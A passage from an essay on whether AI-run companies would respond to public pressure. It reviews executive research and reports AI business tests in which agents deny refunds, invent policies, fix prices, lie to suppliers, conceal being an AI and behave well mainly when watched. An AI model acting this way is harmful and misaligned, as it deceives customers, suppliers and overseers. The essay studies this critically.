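Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew (2010), in *The Effects of Executives on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, tracked 908 executives as they moved between companies. The difference between having an executive in the top quarter for effect on tax and one in the bottom quarter changed a company's effective tax rate, the share of its profit that goes in tax, by about 11%. Few chief executives plan taxes themselves. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010), the researchers suggest that chief executives influence the tax bill by setting the "tone at the top". The study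 follows executives who changed companies, as Bertrand and Schoar did, so it is open to the same doubts about boards' choices and lucky matches between executives and companies.

Dyreng and colleagues found no strong link between tax avoidance and an executive's education or experience in finance. *Top Management Team Intrapersonal Functional Diversity and Tax Avoidance* (Plečnik and Wang, 2020) reviews later studies that looked at character instead. Executives suspected of evading their own taxes were more likely to put their companies into tax shelters, as were narcissistic chief executives, whom the researchers identified partly by their pay and their prominence in the annual report. Companies run by managers with military experience paid an estimated $1m to $2m more tax a year.

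However, low tax payments can reflect managers' skill rather than a lack of scruples. Plečnik and Wang's own study covers 12,431 company-years from 2000 to 2016 and looks at whether top managers had worked in many parts of a business. Replacing one specialist in the top team with a generalist was associated with about $3.25m less tax a year. Teams with more generalists did not rely on risky schemes, and were apparently just better at getting information from other departments. An AI manager with access to every department's files would have the same advantage, so its company might pay less tax than one run by a human with the same scruples.

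*Incentives for Tax Planning and Avoidance* (Graham, Hanlon and colleagues, 2013) surveyed nearly 600 tax executives, and 69% rated reputation as an important reason for turning down a tax plan, making it the second most important reason. The executives may have meant the company's reputation, their own or both. If they meant the company's, they were predicting how a tax plan would affect it, and an AI manager could make the same prediction.

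### The chief executive's politics

A manager's values can also affect whether anybody puts pressure on a company at all. *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure* (Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick, 2014) studied when employees of large companies formed lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender groups between 1985 and 2004, when joining one was generally thought risky. It used records of political donations to measure chief executives' views and found that employees were more likely to organise under a liberal chief executive.

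The effect was stronger where the chief executive had more power and where the workplace was more conservative, so a sympathetic chief executive mattered more. It was also stronger in the movement's early years. Employees seem to have considered how sympathetic their listener would be before they spoke up. Staff could ask an AI manager directly about its sympathies, but they would have to trust its answer, because they could not check it against thirty years of donations and conversations.

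Personal politics mattered less when companies took a public stand. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Drives Corporate Activism?* (2025), Anna McKean and Brayden King studied which of 1,328 American companies signed four open letters from 2016 and 2017 on progressive causes, including the Paris climate agreement and opposition to a travel ban. Only 118 companies signed any of them. Neither the chief executive's politics, nor the top managers', nor the staff's predicted signing on its own, but companies were 14% more likely to sign when both the top managers and the staff were progressive. King concludes that chief executives are unlikely to take an unpopular stand alone. This fits the card-spending evidence, in which a board's views predicted its company's public stances poorly.

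The two studies can both be right, because letting employees start a group exposes a company to much less criticism than signing a letter against a president's policy. A chief executive's sympathies probably matter most in small decisions that outsiders don't see.

### What a scandal does to the people in charge

Managers have good reason to fear some scandals. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked all 2,206 people whom the American authorities held responsible in 788 cases of false accounting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, most of them explicitly fired; 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, including jail sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

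Penalties look much lighter in a later study that included more kinds of cases. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) covers serious cases from 2003 to 2015, most of which came from shareholder lawsuits and corrected accounts instead of official charges. Only 39% of the executives were fired when the misconduct came out, and 64% of those fired found new work, usually at small private companies. Being caught cost an average of $26.7m, against an average benefit of $10m, but 25.9% of the executives still came out ahead.

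The two sets of figures measure different things. Karpoff and colleagues counted people the authorities had already singled out, and did so at the end of the case. Amiram and colleagues included companies where investors only suspected fraud. In the cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, they also left out anyone facing a criminal investigation, the people with the most to fear.

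On the later study's averages, an executive who counted only money would cheat if the chance of discovery was below about 37%. Amiram and colleagues made the calculation for each person and found that at a 25% chance of discovery, more than half would have gained on balance. Presumably most executives still don't cheat. Prison explains part of that, and disgrace and conscience may too, but the study does not try to put a money value on those two.

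Much of what a manager personally loses is a share of the company's loss. One finance chief in the sample lost about $7.1m on his shares when the price fell, but only $404,000 in future pay and $130,000 in repayments and fines. Owners of an AI-run company would face the same fall in the share price and could tell their AI manager to avoid it. The threat of jail would deter nobody unless the law held a director or owner responsible.

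In all these cases, investors lost money. Karpoff and colleagues found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct cost shareholders more. If the same holds for pollution, where shareholders usually lose little beyond the legal penalty, a manager's job would be fairly safe, and only disapproval and her own conscience would be left to restrain her.

### Doing good with other people's money

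So far, a manager's feelings have appeared as a protection for the public. A less flattering view is that managers spend shareholders' money to win admiration for themselves. Economists call this an agency cost, a loss that owners bear because the manager pursues her own aims. On this view, a company's good works are a perk for its managers, like a corporate jet, and a profit-seeking AI manager would be right to cancel them.

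Cheng, Hong and Shue (2023), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, tested the idea using the 2003 cut in US dividend tax. Suppose a chief executive owns 5% of a company and spends $1m of its money on a concert hall named after her. If the company had paid out that money as dividends instead, she would have kept $32,500 after tax at 35%, or $42,500 after tax at 15%. The lower tax rate therefore makes the concert hall cost her more, although the company pays the same.

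The tax cut should have the greatest effect on managers with moderate stakes. A manager who owns 0.1% of the company gives up less than $1,000 before or after the cut and will hardly notice the difference. One who owns half the company was already giving up $325,000, so she had probably never agreed to the concert hall. As predicted, Cheng and colleagues found that after the tax cut, responsibility ratings fell more at companies with moderate inside ownership than at others, and those companies' valuations rose more. A 2013 version of the paper also compared companies where shareholders narrowly passed a proposal to strengthen their control over managers with companies where they narrowly rejected one. Ratings grew more slowly where the proposal had passed.

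This is strong evidence that some corporate good works depend on who decides and who pays, which supports the view that pressure works through people. It also suggests that managers' generosity is fairly easy to discourage. Few people with a firm conviction about pollution would change their minds over the tax on dividends.

The spending may still have been useful, because it was meant to benefit people other than the investors, who valued the companies more highly without it. The Society for Financial Studies, which summarised the research, also points to the opposing view that responsible conduct is profitable on average. Both can be true if the first dollars a company spends on its neighbours pay for themselves and the last ones don't. A profit-maximising AI manager would cut only the spending that doesn't pay for itself, even if some of it cleaned up a river.

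Fear for their jobs can also make managers give in to bad demands, such as a hedge fund's order to close a research department. There is less evidence that staff can win concessions just by being loud. McKean and King's result is evidence against this, since progressive employees made no difference without progressive managers.

Pride, by contrast, can make managers respond worse to pressure. The pulp mill whose managers stopped talking to its neighbours may have lost money as a result, and one of the studies that Plečnik and Wang review found that overconfident chief executives avoid more tax. Replacing managers with AI would therefore remove some of the worst responses to pressure as well as some of the best.

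### How large the personal part is

A manager's own reasons can be expressed as an amount of company money. The manager in the first worked example would turn down a practice worth up to $5m to the company rather than face embarrassment. Call this amount h. She gives way to a campaign if

L + h > c

where L is what the company would lose by resisting and c is what it would lose by giving way. For an AI manager that cares only about profit, h is zero.

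In the studies that find the largest effects, differences between managers change the outcome by roughly a tenth, as with the 9.1% for daughters and the 11% for tax. The studies that find the smallest effects, such as those of randomised careers and sudden deaths, suggest that these differences may hardly affect financial policy. About a quarter of the boycotts King studied won a concession. If a more sympathetic chief executive raised that by a tenth, to 27.5%, she would change the result of about one boycott in forty.

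That may be far too low an estimate of what an AI manager would remove, because all these studies compare people with other people and so can't detect shame that everybody feels equally. Suppose every manager would give up between $4m and $6m of the company's money to avoid disgrace. The studies could detect only the $2m spread between managers. Replacing them all with AI managers that felt no shame would remove the whole effect, about $5m per manager on average.

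The estimates could also be too high, because they count differences in skill and taste as well as in conscience, and because some of the sympathetic managers would have acted without any campaign. The survey of directors about chief executives' pay is weak evidence that the part managers share is not small. A comparison with a manager known to have no such feelings would be more informative, but nobody had such a manager to compare with until AI systems began running businesses.

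### The same manager in every company

If copies of one AI model ran thousands of companies, the old assumption that managers are interchangeable would be nearly true. This would matter to campaigners even if the model cared about disapproval exactly as much as the average person does.

Suppose 100 companies each use a practice worth c = $10m, and h is spread evenly between zero and $10m across their human managers. The table shows how many companies give way as a campaign threatens larger losses.

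| Loss the campaign threatens (L) | Human managers | Copies of an AI with h of zero | Copies of an AI with h of $5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| $4m | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| $6m | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| $8m | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| $11m | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Some human managers will give way to even a weak campaign. Copies of an AI with the average person's sensitivity would all hold out until the campaign passed $5m, and then all give way. Campaigns usually start weak, and Briscoe and colleagues found that the chief executive's views mattered most when the movement was young. A company that gives way early also shows the others that the change is affordable. If no company goes first, campaigners have no example to point to and may run out of money or supporters before they reach the threshold.

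The uniformity would sometimes help the public. None of the copies would be narcissists or tax evaders, so campaigners would not have to repeat their campaign against the most stubborn tenth of managers. But if the developer had set h too low, no company would have a more scrupulous manager to show that something was wrong.

In practice the jump would be less abrupt, because companies differ in how much a practice is worth to them and how much they would lose by resisting. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos argue that in complex businesses, small differences in managers' expertise grow into large differences between companies, because managers focus their limited attention on what they know best. Copies of one model would have the same expertise and would probably overlook the same things.

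Owners could restore some variety by giving their AI managers different instructions. Boards already choose executives partly for their style, and Fee and colleagues found larger changes where boards had more candidates to choose from. Owners choosing among a handful of AI models would have few candidates, although each model could follow a wide range of instructions. But few owners are likely to specify how much profit to give up when the neighbours complain, and if most don't, the model's default will apply to all their companies.

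## How AI systems behave when they run a business

If most owners never tell their AI managers how much profit to give up for the public's benefit, a lot will depend on how the models behave by default. The best evidence comes from real and simulated vending machines run by AI. Customers write to the AI to complain about faulty items, and researchers can read its reasoning as it decides whether to refund them.

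A refund request is mild pressure, and simulated customers don't organise boycotts or call newspapers. They still have more influence than the neighbours of a smelly factory, because the AI manager is trying to make money from them.

### A year of running a vending machine

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, the research firm that runs the shop and café mentioned earlier, to have 20 commercially available models each run a vending machine for a simulated year. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.2. The Harvard Gazette describes the work in *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*.

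Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks. It had to find suppliers online, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and deal with complaints. In some runs four agents competed in the same market and could e-mail one another. The researchers asked the agents to maximise profit and gave no instructions about whether to cut corners.

Many AI agents cut corners. Some refused refunds by describing defects as normal product variation, and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Three agents fixed prices together as the "Bay Street Triumvirate" until one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices and called it a "declaration of war". Soltes said the agents' misconduct was deliberate and meant to increase profit.

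The price-fixing could be casual. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, a 2026 study of e-mails between AI vending operators, reproduces one in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposes to Google's Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offers to share supplier contacts. In its reasoning, Claude treated the e-mail as another of the day's routine tasks, between placing an order and checking the bank balance.

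Early models failed in a different way. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the first version of the simulation, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its orders had arrived and could not stock the machine. It searched for emergency contacts, sent a formal notice that the business was closing, and then protested when it was still charged the daily fee. Its desperate-sounding messages were all about its own confusion. The models that Soltes and Jung tested were competent enough to choose how they treated customers.

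### When reading a complaint costs money

The agents paid $2 a day to operate the machine, plus a fee for the text they processed, so reasoning cost them money. In their reasoning logs, they weighed refund decisions carefully at first but later dismissed most requests, often without reviewing them. Soltes compared this to the short-sightedness of people under similar constraints.

An AI manager that cares only about profit should read a complaint if

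q × G > t

where t is the cost of reading it and thinking about it, q is the chance that it deserves a response, and G is what the company gains by responding. Suppose a regular customer of an ordinary shop complains about a $3 item. She brings in $40 of profit a year, and ignoring her makes her 20% more likely to leave. A refund then saves an expected $8 for $3, a gain of $5. If half of all complaints are like hers, reading one is worth $2.50, far more than a few cents of computing.

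In the vending simulation, G may well be zero. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which describes the current version, lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the factors that determine sales, but not the operator's reputation. The instructions also tell the agent that it "will be judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. If cheated customers keep buying, it is more profitable to ignore their e-mails, which is what the agents did.

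The refund results fit the view that pressure works through money, because the agents gave almost nothing to people with no leverage. But the results don't show how the same agents would treat customers who could leave.

The cost of reading messages creates a further problem for campaigners, even where reputation matters. The pulp mill that spent $13m on odour control had been receiving more than 300 complaints a year. Each complaint was worth very little to the mill, and an AI manager that judged them one at a time might stop opening them before it noticed a pattern. A human manager can ignore letters too, but her neighbours can also complain to her in person. An owner could fix this fairly cheaply by having the AI read a random sample of complaints, however much that costs.

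### Newer models

Claude Opus 5 set a record in the simulation in mid-2026, averaging $11,182 at the end of the year. It also invented rival offers when bargaining with suppliers. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs of the competitive version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won despite refunding $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and computing by leaving refund e-mails unanswered, since it saw no clear penalty.

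Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products between rivals. It broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one. Agents could report problems to a management address, but every message got the same noncommittal automatic reply, and nobody ever intervened.

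Andon Labs tested three more models in September 2026. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Even by this strict definition, all three lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. Its current supplier had refused to discount the soda to $1.00, but the new supplier matched that price.

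| Model | Average balance after a year, running alone | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed price cartels in all six competitive games, paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
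| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid $655 in refunds in the competitive games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price-fixing about thirty times, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

The model that earned the most never lied, so misconduct was not necessary to earn the most. Refunds also cost little. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds over six games, or about $109 a game, which is little more than 1% of what it earned in an average year on its own. Opus 5 saved very little by treating its customers badly.

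The two Claude models also show that a model's conduct can change quickly. Opus 5 took part in price-fixing in every competitive game, and its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to every time. Developers can evidently produce a model that turns down profitable misconduct, whether or not Anthropic was trying to prevent price-fixing in particular. But Opus 5.5 still refused refunds, so it did not improve in everything a customer might care about. Conduct can also get worse. Andon Labs had used earlier GPT models as its example of making money honestly, but GPT-6 Sol was the first one it saw lie to suppliers. A company that updates its software may therefore get a less scrupulous manager without anyone choosing one.

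An AI system's good conduct may sometimes depend on the chance of being caught. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made much less money than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes it as better behaved than earlier Claude models and "scared of getting caught". Bad publicity might influence such a model even when little money was at stake, but the model might behave worse once it was confident that nobody was watching.

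### What happens when penalties are real

*Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, charges agents substantial fines if they trade without the required approvals. The strongest models rarely or never broke this rule. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no violations, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash had very few. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650.

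Both models paid about $2,280 per violation, so the weaker models kept paying the same price without learning from it. An AI manager that doesn't learn from a fine probably won't learn from a boycott either. The strong models may have obeyed because of the fines, or they may have sought approval anyway. Running the same marketplace without fines would show which. The models that made the most money were not consistently the best at customer service.

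Pressure from people can also change a model's behavior without any fine. In tests of whether twelve models would follow regulations, demands from managers, financial incentives, news of what others were getting away with, and pressure from employees each led to many violations. Employees could persuade an obedient agent to break a rule or a disobedient one to start following it. In 94% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it went on to break.

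These results suggest that AI managers do more than calculate. If employees can change an AI's decision just by arguing with it, persuasion still works in some form. But it worked for bad causes as well as good ones, so the public could rely on it only if the people talking to the AI were on the public's side.

### Andon Market

Simulated staff and customers can't be hurt, which may affect how a model treats them. Andon Labs has also put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. The shop opened on 1 April 2026, selling books, candles, prints and games.

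Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It advertised the jobs online and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Luna said that mentioning this in the advertisement would confuse people and probably put off good candidates.

Luna was right that some people might disapprove of an AI boss, and it responded by not mentioning that the boss was an AI. This is a small example of the problem with relying on a manager's forecasts of disapproval. An AI that can predict disapproval can avoid it by changing its conduct or by not telling people, and not telling them is usually easier.

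The best-known decision at the shop was to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave the employee warnings and arranged more training, but took no further action until Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Luna had also thought that a person should have the dismissal conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

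Andon Labs published its own account on 14 August. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the firm as saying that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The firm admitted that it had to remind Luna to act, but said it had not been sure current models would make such a decision. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

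Forgetting explains Luna's delay as well as patience or kindness does. The case also gives little evidence of how Luna would respond to objections, because there don't seem to have been many. The colleague who spoke to Pirate Wires was not upset by the dismissal and said the job was the easiest he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity" of a manager. He worried more that the shop wasn't making money.

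Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. It says nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgement, though Fortune (2026) notes that it added "For now." Anyone who thought the dismissal unfair could therefore have complained to the people who reviewed it. Andon Market has human owners and human staff, so it belongs to the second degree of AI control. Its owners are unusually attentive because their company studies Luna's mistakes.

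### How Luna deals with customers and critics

In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, two specialists in digital psychiatry, tried to buy mugs at Andon Market. Customers order by talking to Luna on a wired telephone, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. They e-mailed back and forth with Luna for about two weeks. Payment links failed, instructions contradicted each other, some messages got no reply, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

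Outsiders would have trouble telling this kind of service from the deliberate neglect in the simulations. In the Harvard logs, agents decided that refunds weren't worth thinking about, while Luna's failures look more like incompetence. Customers would have to respond differently to each, because a threat to shop elsewhere might persuade an agent that neglects refunds on purpose but can't repair a broken payment link.

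Luna has also responded publicly to mostly sceptical comments about the shop, writing in *On Running a Real Business* that the scepticism was fair. When somebody asked for logs that separated the AI's decisions from those of humans, Luna agreed that transparency matters. It said it ordered stock and changed staff schedules by itself but asked its human board for help when a checkout tool broke.

A human manager who wrote a reply like that would probably have felt some discomfort first, and the discomfort might have affected what she did next. An AI can produce a courteous answer in seconds at almost no cost. A decision that Luna made differently because of the comments would be better evidence of their influence.

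The OECD entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna made false statements about the shop, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI wrote the entry's summary from news reports, so it is weak evidence for the details. The Next Web describes the attempted hire in Afghanistan as a mistake made while hiring a painter for the shopfront.

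Another reason customers have little power over the shop is that its owner doesn't rely on sales. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) includes a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Andon Labs never expected it to make a profit and is paying for it as an experiment, so a boycott can't threaten it.

### Customers who talk the AI round

The simulated agents refused nearly everyone, but some real AI shopkeepers have given in too easily. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the AI running another vending machine into giving away its whole stock, and the business went bankrupt.

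The AI shopkeepers responded to social pressure in that people got what they wanted by asking. But the shopkeepers' decisions depended on who wrote to them and how cleverly. A company that answers to the public makes decisions based on how many people they would hurt and how badly, including people who never write. A shopkeeper that gives a persuasive customer a free tungsten cube might also overpay a persuasive supplier, and in both cases someone outside the conversation pays.

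If a factory's AI manager were as easily persuaded as Claudius, it might agree on Monday to close the vents at night because residents complained about the smell, then agree on Tuesday to reopen them because a large customer wanted faster deliveries. Its decisions would depend on who had written last. A well-funded industry group could also use software to send thousands of sympathetic letters from invented residents, so an easily persuaded manager may serve organised interests better than neighbours.

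The way customers reached the AI may explain part of the contrast with the simulations. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where customers could message the agents on Slack, a workplace chat service, and ask for special orders. A person in a live conversation can keep trying new arguments, while an agent can easily ignore an e-mail from a simulated customer. The models also differed, and the simulated agents' instructions mentioned little except profit.

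In a second phase, Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper a newer model and tools for tracking customers and stock, and opened machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Revenue rose and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. According to The Next Web, Anthropic still found the shopkeeper worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Developers will keep trying to make AI managers harder to manipulate, and a model trained to distrust customers' sad stories may distrust true ones as well.

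The most recent real trial was too short to show much about how AI systems run a business. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help. All 15 businesses lost money, and together they made only 12 sales, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing an average of $89 a business, though it made no sales.

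However, Andon Labs had learned from the simulations to require these businesses to offer easy refunds and to ban unsolicited messages to potential customers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). An owner who writes rules like these doesn't need a manager that cares about refunds. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and informal social pressure is most useful for harms that nobody anticipated.

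### Choosing how much the AI should care

Rules about refunds settle one question at a time. A more general approach is to decide how much each group of people should count in all of an AI manager's decisions. Foster and Rawski proposed a way to measure how much weight a model gives to shareholders, employees, customers and society, and found that it already ranked the four groups before they changed anything. When they tried to change the weights, fine-tuning worked better than instructions.

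The idea of a weight can be written as

score = w₁ × shareholders + w₂ × employees + w₃ × customers + w₄ × society

where each group's term is how much a decision helps or harms it, and the manager picks the option with the highest score. Nobody has to ask the manager what its weights are, because its choices reveal them. Suppose it closes a plant to save $2m when 20 people would lose their jobs, but keeps the plant open when 40 would. It is treating one job as worth somewhere between $50,000 and $100,000 of profit. Enough choices of this kind narrow the range, and the same method can be used on any group whose gains and losses the researchers can describe.

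Instructions are a clumsy way to set such weights. If an owner tells a model to give society a weight of 20%, the model has to work out what that means for a noisy delivery yard, and it may reach a different answer each time. Fine-tuning can train it on hundreds of example decisions that all make the trade-off the same way, which is probably one reason for Foster and Rawski's result. A later instruction may also override an earlier one, which matters if the owner becomes impatient for profit.

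Instructions have some effect. TechRepublic describes the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model. In the tests of twelve models, adding the regulation to the standing instructions reduced violations but did not end them.

Foster and Rawski used a single small model, so their result may not hold for the much larger ones that run businesses. Larger models generally follow complicated instructions better, which could shrink the advantage of fine-tuning, and they may start with a different ranking. Comparing several large models from different developers would be worth the expense, because a model's default ranking would apply in every company that never changed it.

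A human manager's h, the previous section's term for the amount of company money a manager would give up rather than face a campaign, depends partly on who is watching. A manager with a fixed weight on society would instead give up the same amount whether or not anyone complained, which is better for people whom nobody listens to. But if that manager has underestimated the harm, a complaint helps only if it changes the estimate. Developers would need to train the model to treat complaints as evidence about harm, and to check them.

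### AI as the company's spokesman

Companies may use AI to answer criticism before they use it to decide whether the criticism is right. *Crisis-Bench* tests how well an AI public relations agent handles a corporate crisis over seven simulated days, using 80 storylines from eight industries. The agent knows facts that the public does not and must decide what to say. The simulation measures the agent's performance by a share price based on the public's reaction.

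In *Crisis-Bench*, ethical concerns about withholding information kept some models from doing the job well, while others held facts back and kept the share price steadier. The paper treats rigid honesty as a handicap in this kind of work and argues that models should adapt to professional settings where discretion is normal. Campaigners may find these results less welcome, because a model that scores well reduces the damage criticism does to a company, which makes the criticism less likely to change anything.

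Human public relations departments already answer critics with reassuring messages, such as the press releases that McDonnell and King counted after boycotts. An AI could write a different message for every critic and test them on simulated readers before sending any. If the same system runs both the factory and the press office, it can directly compare the cost of a better message with the cost of polluting less.

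*Crisis-Bench* measures how well a model handles criticism, not whether criticism changes what the company does. None of the vending tests measures this effect either, because their customers want only their own money back.

### An experiment on criticism and boycotts

No published experiment seems to have varied public criticism or the threat of a boycott and recorded whether an AI manager changed the company's conduct. Researchers could test this by adapting *Law in Silico* (2025), which simulates a society in which an AI "company" has the sole mission of maximising its capital. The company decides wages, working hours and spending on safety, and receives information about current laws and any court summons. Researchers could leave the law unchanged and send the company newspaper stories and letters instead.

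They would also need customers who can leave. *CoffeeBench* (2026) has six AI-run firms (two farmers, two roasters and two retailers) that trade with one another for 90 simulated days. If one farmer used a harmful pesticide, shoppers could stop buying its coffee and the retailers could switch to the other farmer. This would fix the main weakness of the refund results, which is that bad conduct cost the company nothing.

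Suppose the company saves $5m a year by making deliveries at night, which is legal but keeps the neighbours awake. The experiment could vary four things independently:

- the sales the company can expect to lose, worth nothing, $3m or $6m of profit
- whether the complaint is accurate, which the AI can check in the company's delivery records
- whether critics blame the company or the AI manager itself by name
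- whether ten people write or a thousand

The complaints should arrive among invoices and routine letters, and the AI should pay for the time it spends on them, as in the Harvard study. Otherwise the experiment would measure how an AI answers a question about ethics, when a real company's critics first need someone to read their letter.

The researchers could then fit

log-odds of conceding = a + b₁L + b₂J + b₃N + b₄V

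The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the AI concedes and the chance that it doesn't. L is the expected loss in millions of dollars, J is 1 if the complaint is accurate, N is 1 if the critics name the AI, and V is 1 if a thousand people write. An AI manager that cared only about money would have a large b₁, and its other three coefficients would be close to zero.

Dividing the other coefficients by b₁ converts them to dollars. If b₁ is 0.8 and b₂ is 1.6, an accurate complaint influences the AI as much as another $2m in expected losses. A large b₃ would suggest something that works like concern for its own standing. A large b₄ with a small b₂ would be a bad sign, because it would mean the AI gives in to sheer numbers whether or not the complaint is true.

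The experiment should continue for several months after any concession, because an AI manager might stop the deliveries while people are angry and resume them later, or move them to a street where fewer people know how to complain. Researchers could tell the AI in half the runs that journalists can read its records, and in the other half that nobody outside the company can. If it makes concessions only when told that journalists can read the records, publicity is causing the concessions, and a company that keeps its records private would avoid that pressure.

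Experienced human managers could make the same decisions for comparison. Their neighbours would not hear about those decisions, as they might in real life, so the managers' answers would probably understate how much embarrassment matters. Researchers would also have to repeat the test on each new model, because so much changed between Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

Running each of the 24 combinations of the four variables 20 times would take 480 runs. According to Andon Labs, one simulated year of Vending-Bench costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the experiment would cost about $50,000 with Sol or $390,000 with Astra, and a shorter simulation would be cheaper.

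## Whom outsiders could press if no human manager decides

An AI manager might continue night deliveries despite neighbours' complaints because it values saving $5m a year above their goodwill. The neighbours could then turn to the company's owners, its board, the person who wrote the AI's instructions or the developer of the model.

Each of them can say they didn't schedule the lorries. The owners wanted a profit and have never heard of the delivery yard. The directors approved a system that many other companies use. The person who wrote the AI's instructions told it to keep delivery costs down and didn't think about the time of day. The developer trained a general-purpose model and doesn't know the yard exists. All of this may be true. People in ordinary companies pass the blame around too, but someone there did schedule the lorries, and a persistent reporter can usually find that person.

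An AI manager, unlike a human one, has written instructions that outsiders could press the company to change. Neighbours, for example, could ask the company to publish the instructions and add a ban on deliveries between 11 pm and 6 am. A human manager may forget a promise to stop night deliveries or leave the job, but an AI manager that follows its instructions would apply the ban every night. The company could remove the ban as easily as it added it, and unless it had agreed to publish every change, outsiders wouldn't know until night deliveries resumed.

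### "The AI decided"

Air Canada has already tried a version of this excuse, according to *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026), an essay on the website of the AI company Boardy. In November 2022 the airline's AI support agent told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. That wasn't the airline's policy, and it refused to pay. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't responsible for what the agent had said. The tribunal member called the argument "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay.

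California has had a similar rule since January 2026. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault, so an owner and a developer may blame each other.

Both decisions help people who have a legal claim. Neighbours kept awake by lawful deliveries have none, so they need somebody at the company to feel responsible. A director may feel less responsible when software scheduled the deliveries. In the delegation experiments, people were much more willing to profit from a lie when they only had to set a dial.

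Enriques and Zetzsche (2019) suggest looking instead at the person who selects or controls the software. In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, they argue that conflicts of interest survive automation, and that the key question becomes whether this person has one. The fallacy is to compare perfect machines with fallible people and conclude that companies will no longer need boards. At the delivery company, the person might be an operations director who chose the system that promised the largest savings because her bonus depended on cutting costs. She couldn't plausibly say that the decision had nothing to do with her. But campaigners would first have to find her, and companies seldom announce who chose their software.

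### Corporate guilt without a guilty employee

In Russia, foreign publicity often worked by pushing officials to act. But officials need an offence to act on, and legally there may not be one when an algorithm made the decision, as Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, explains on the Oxford Law Blogs.

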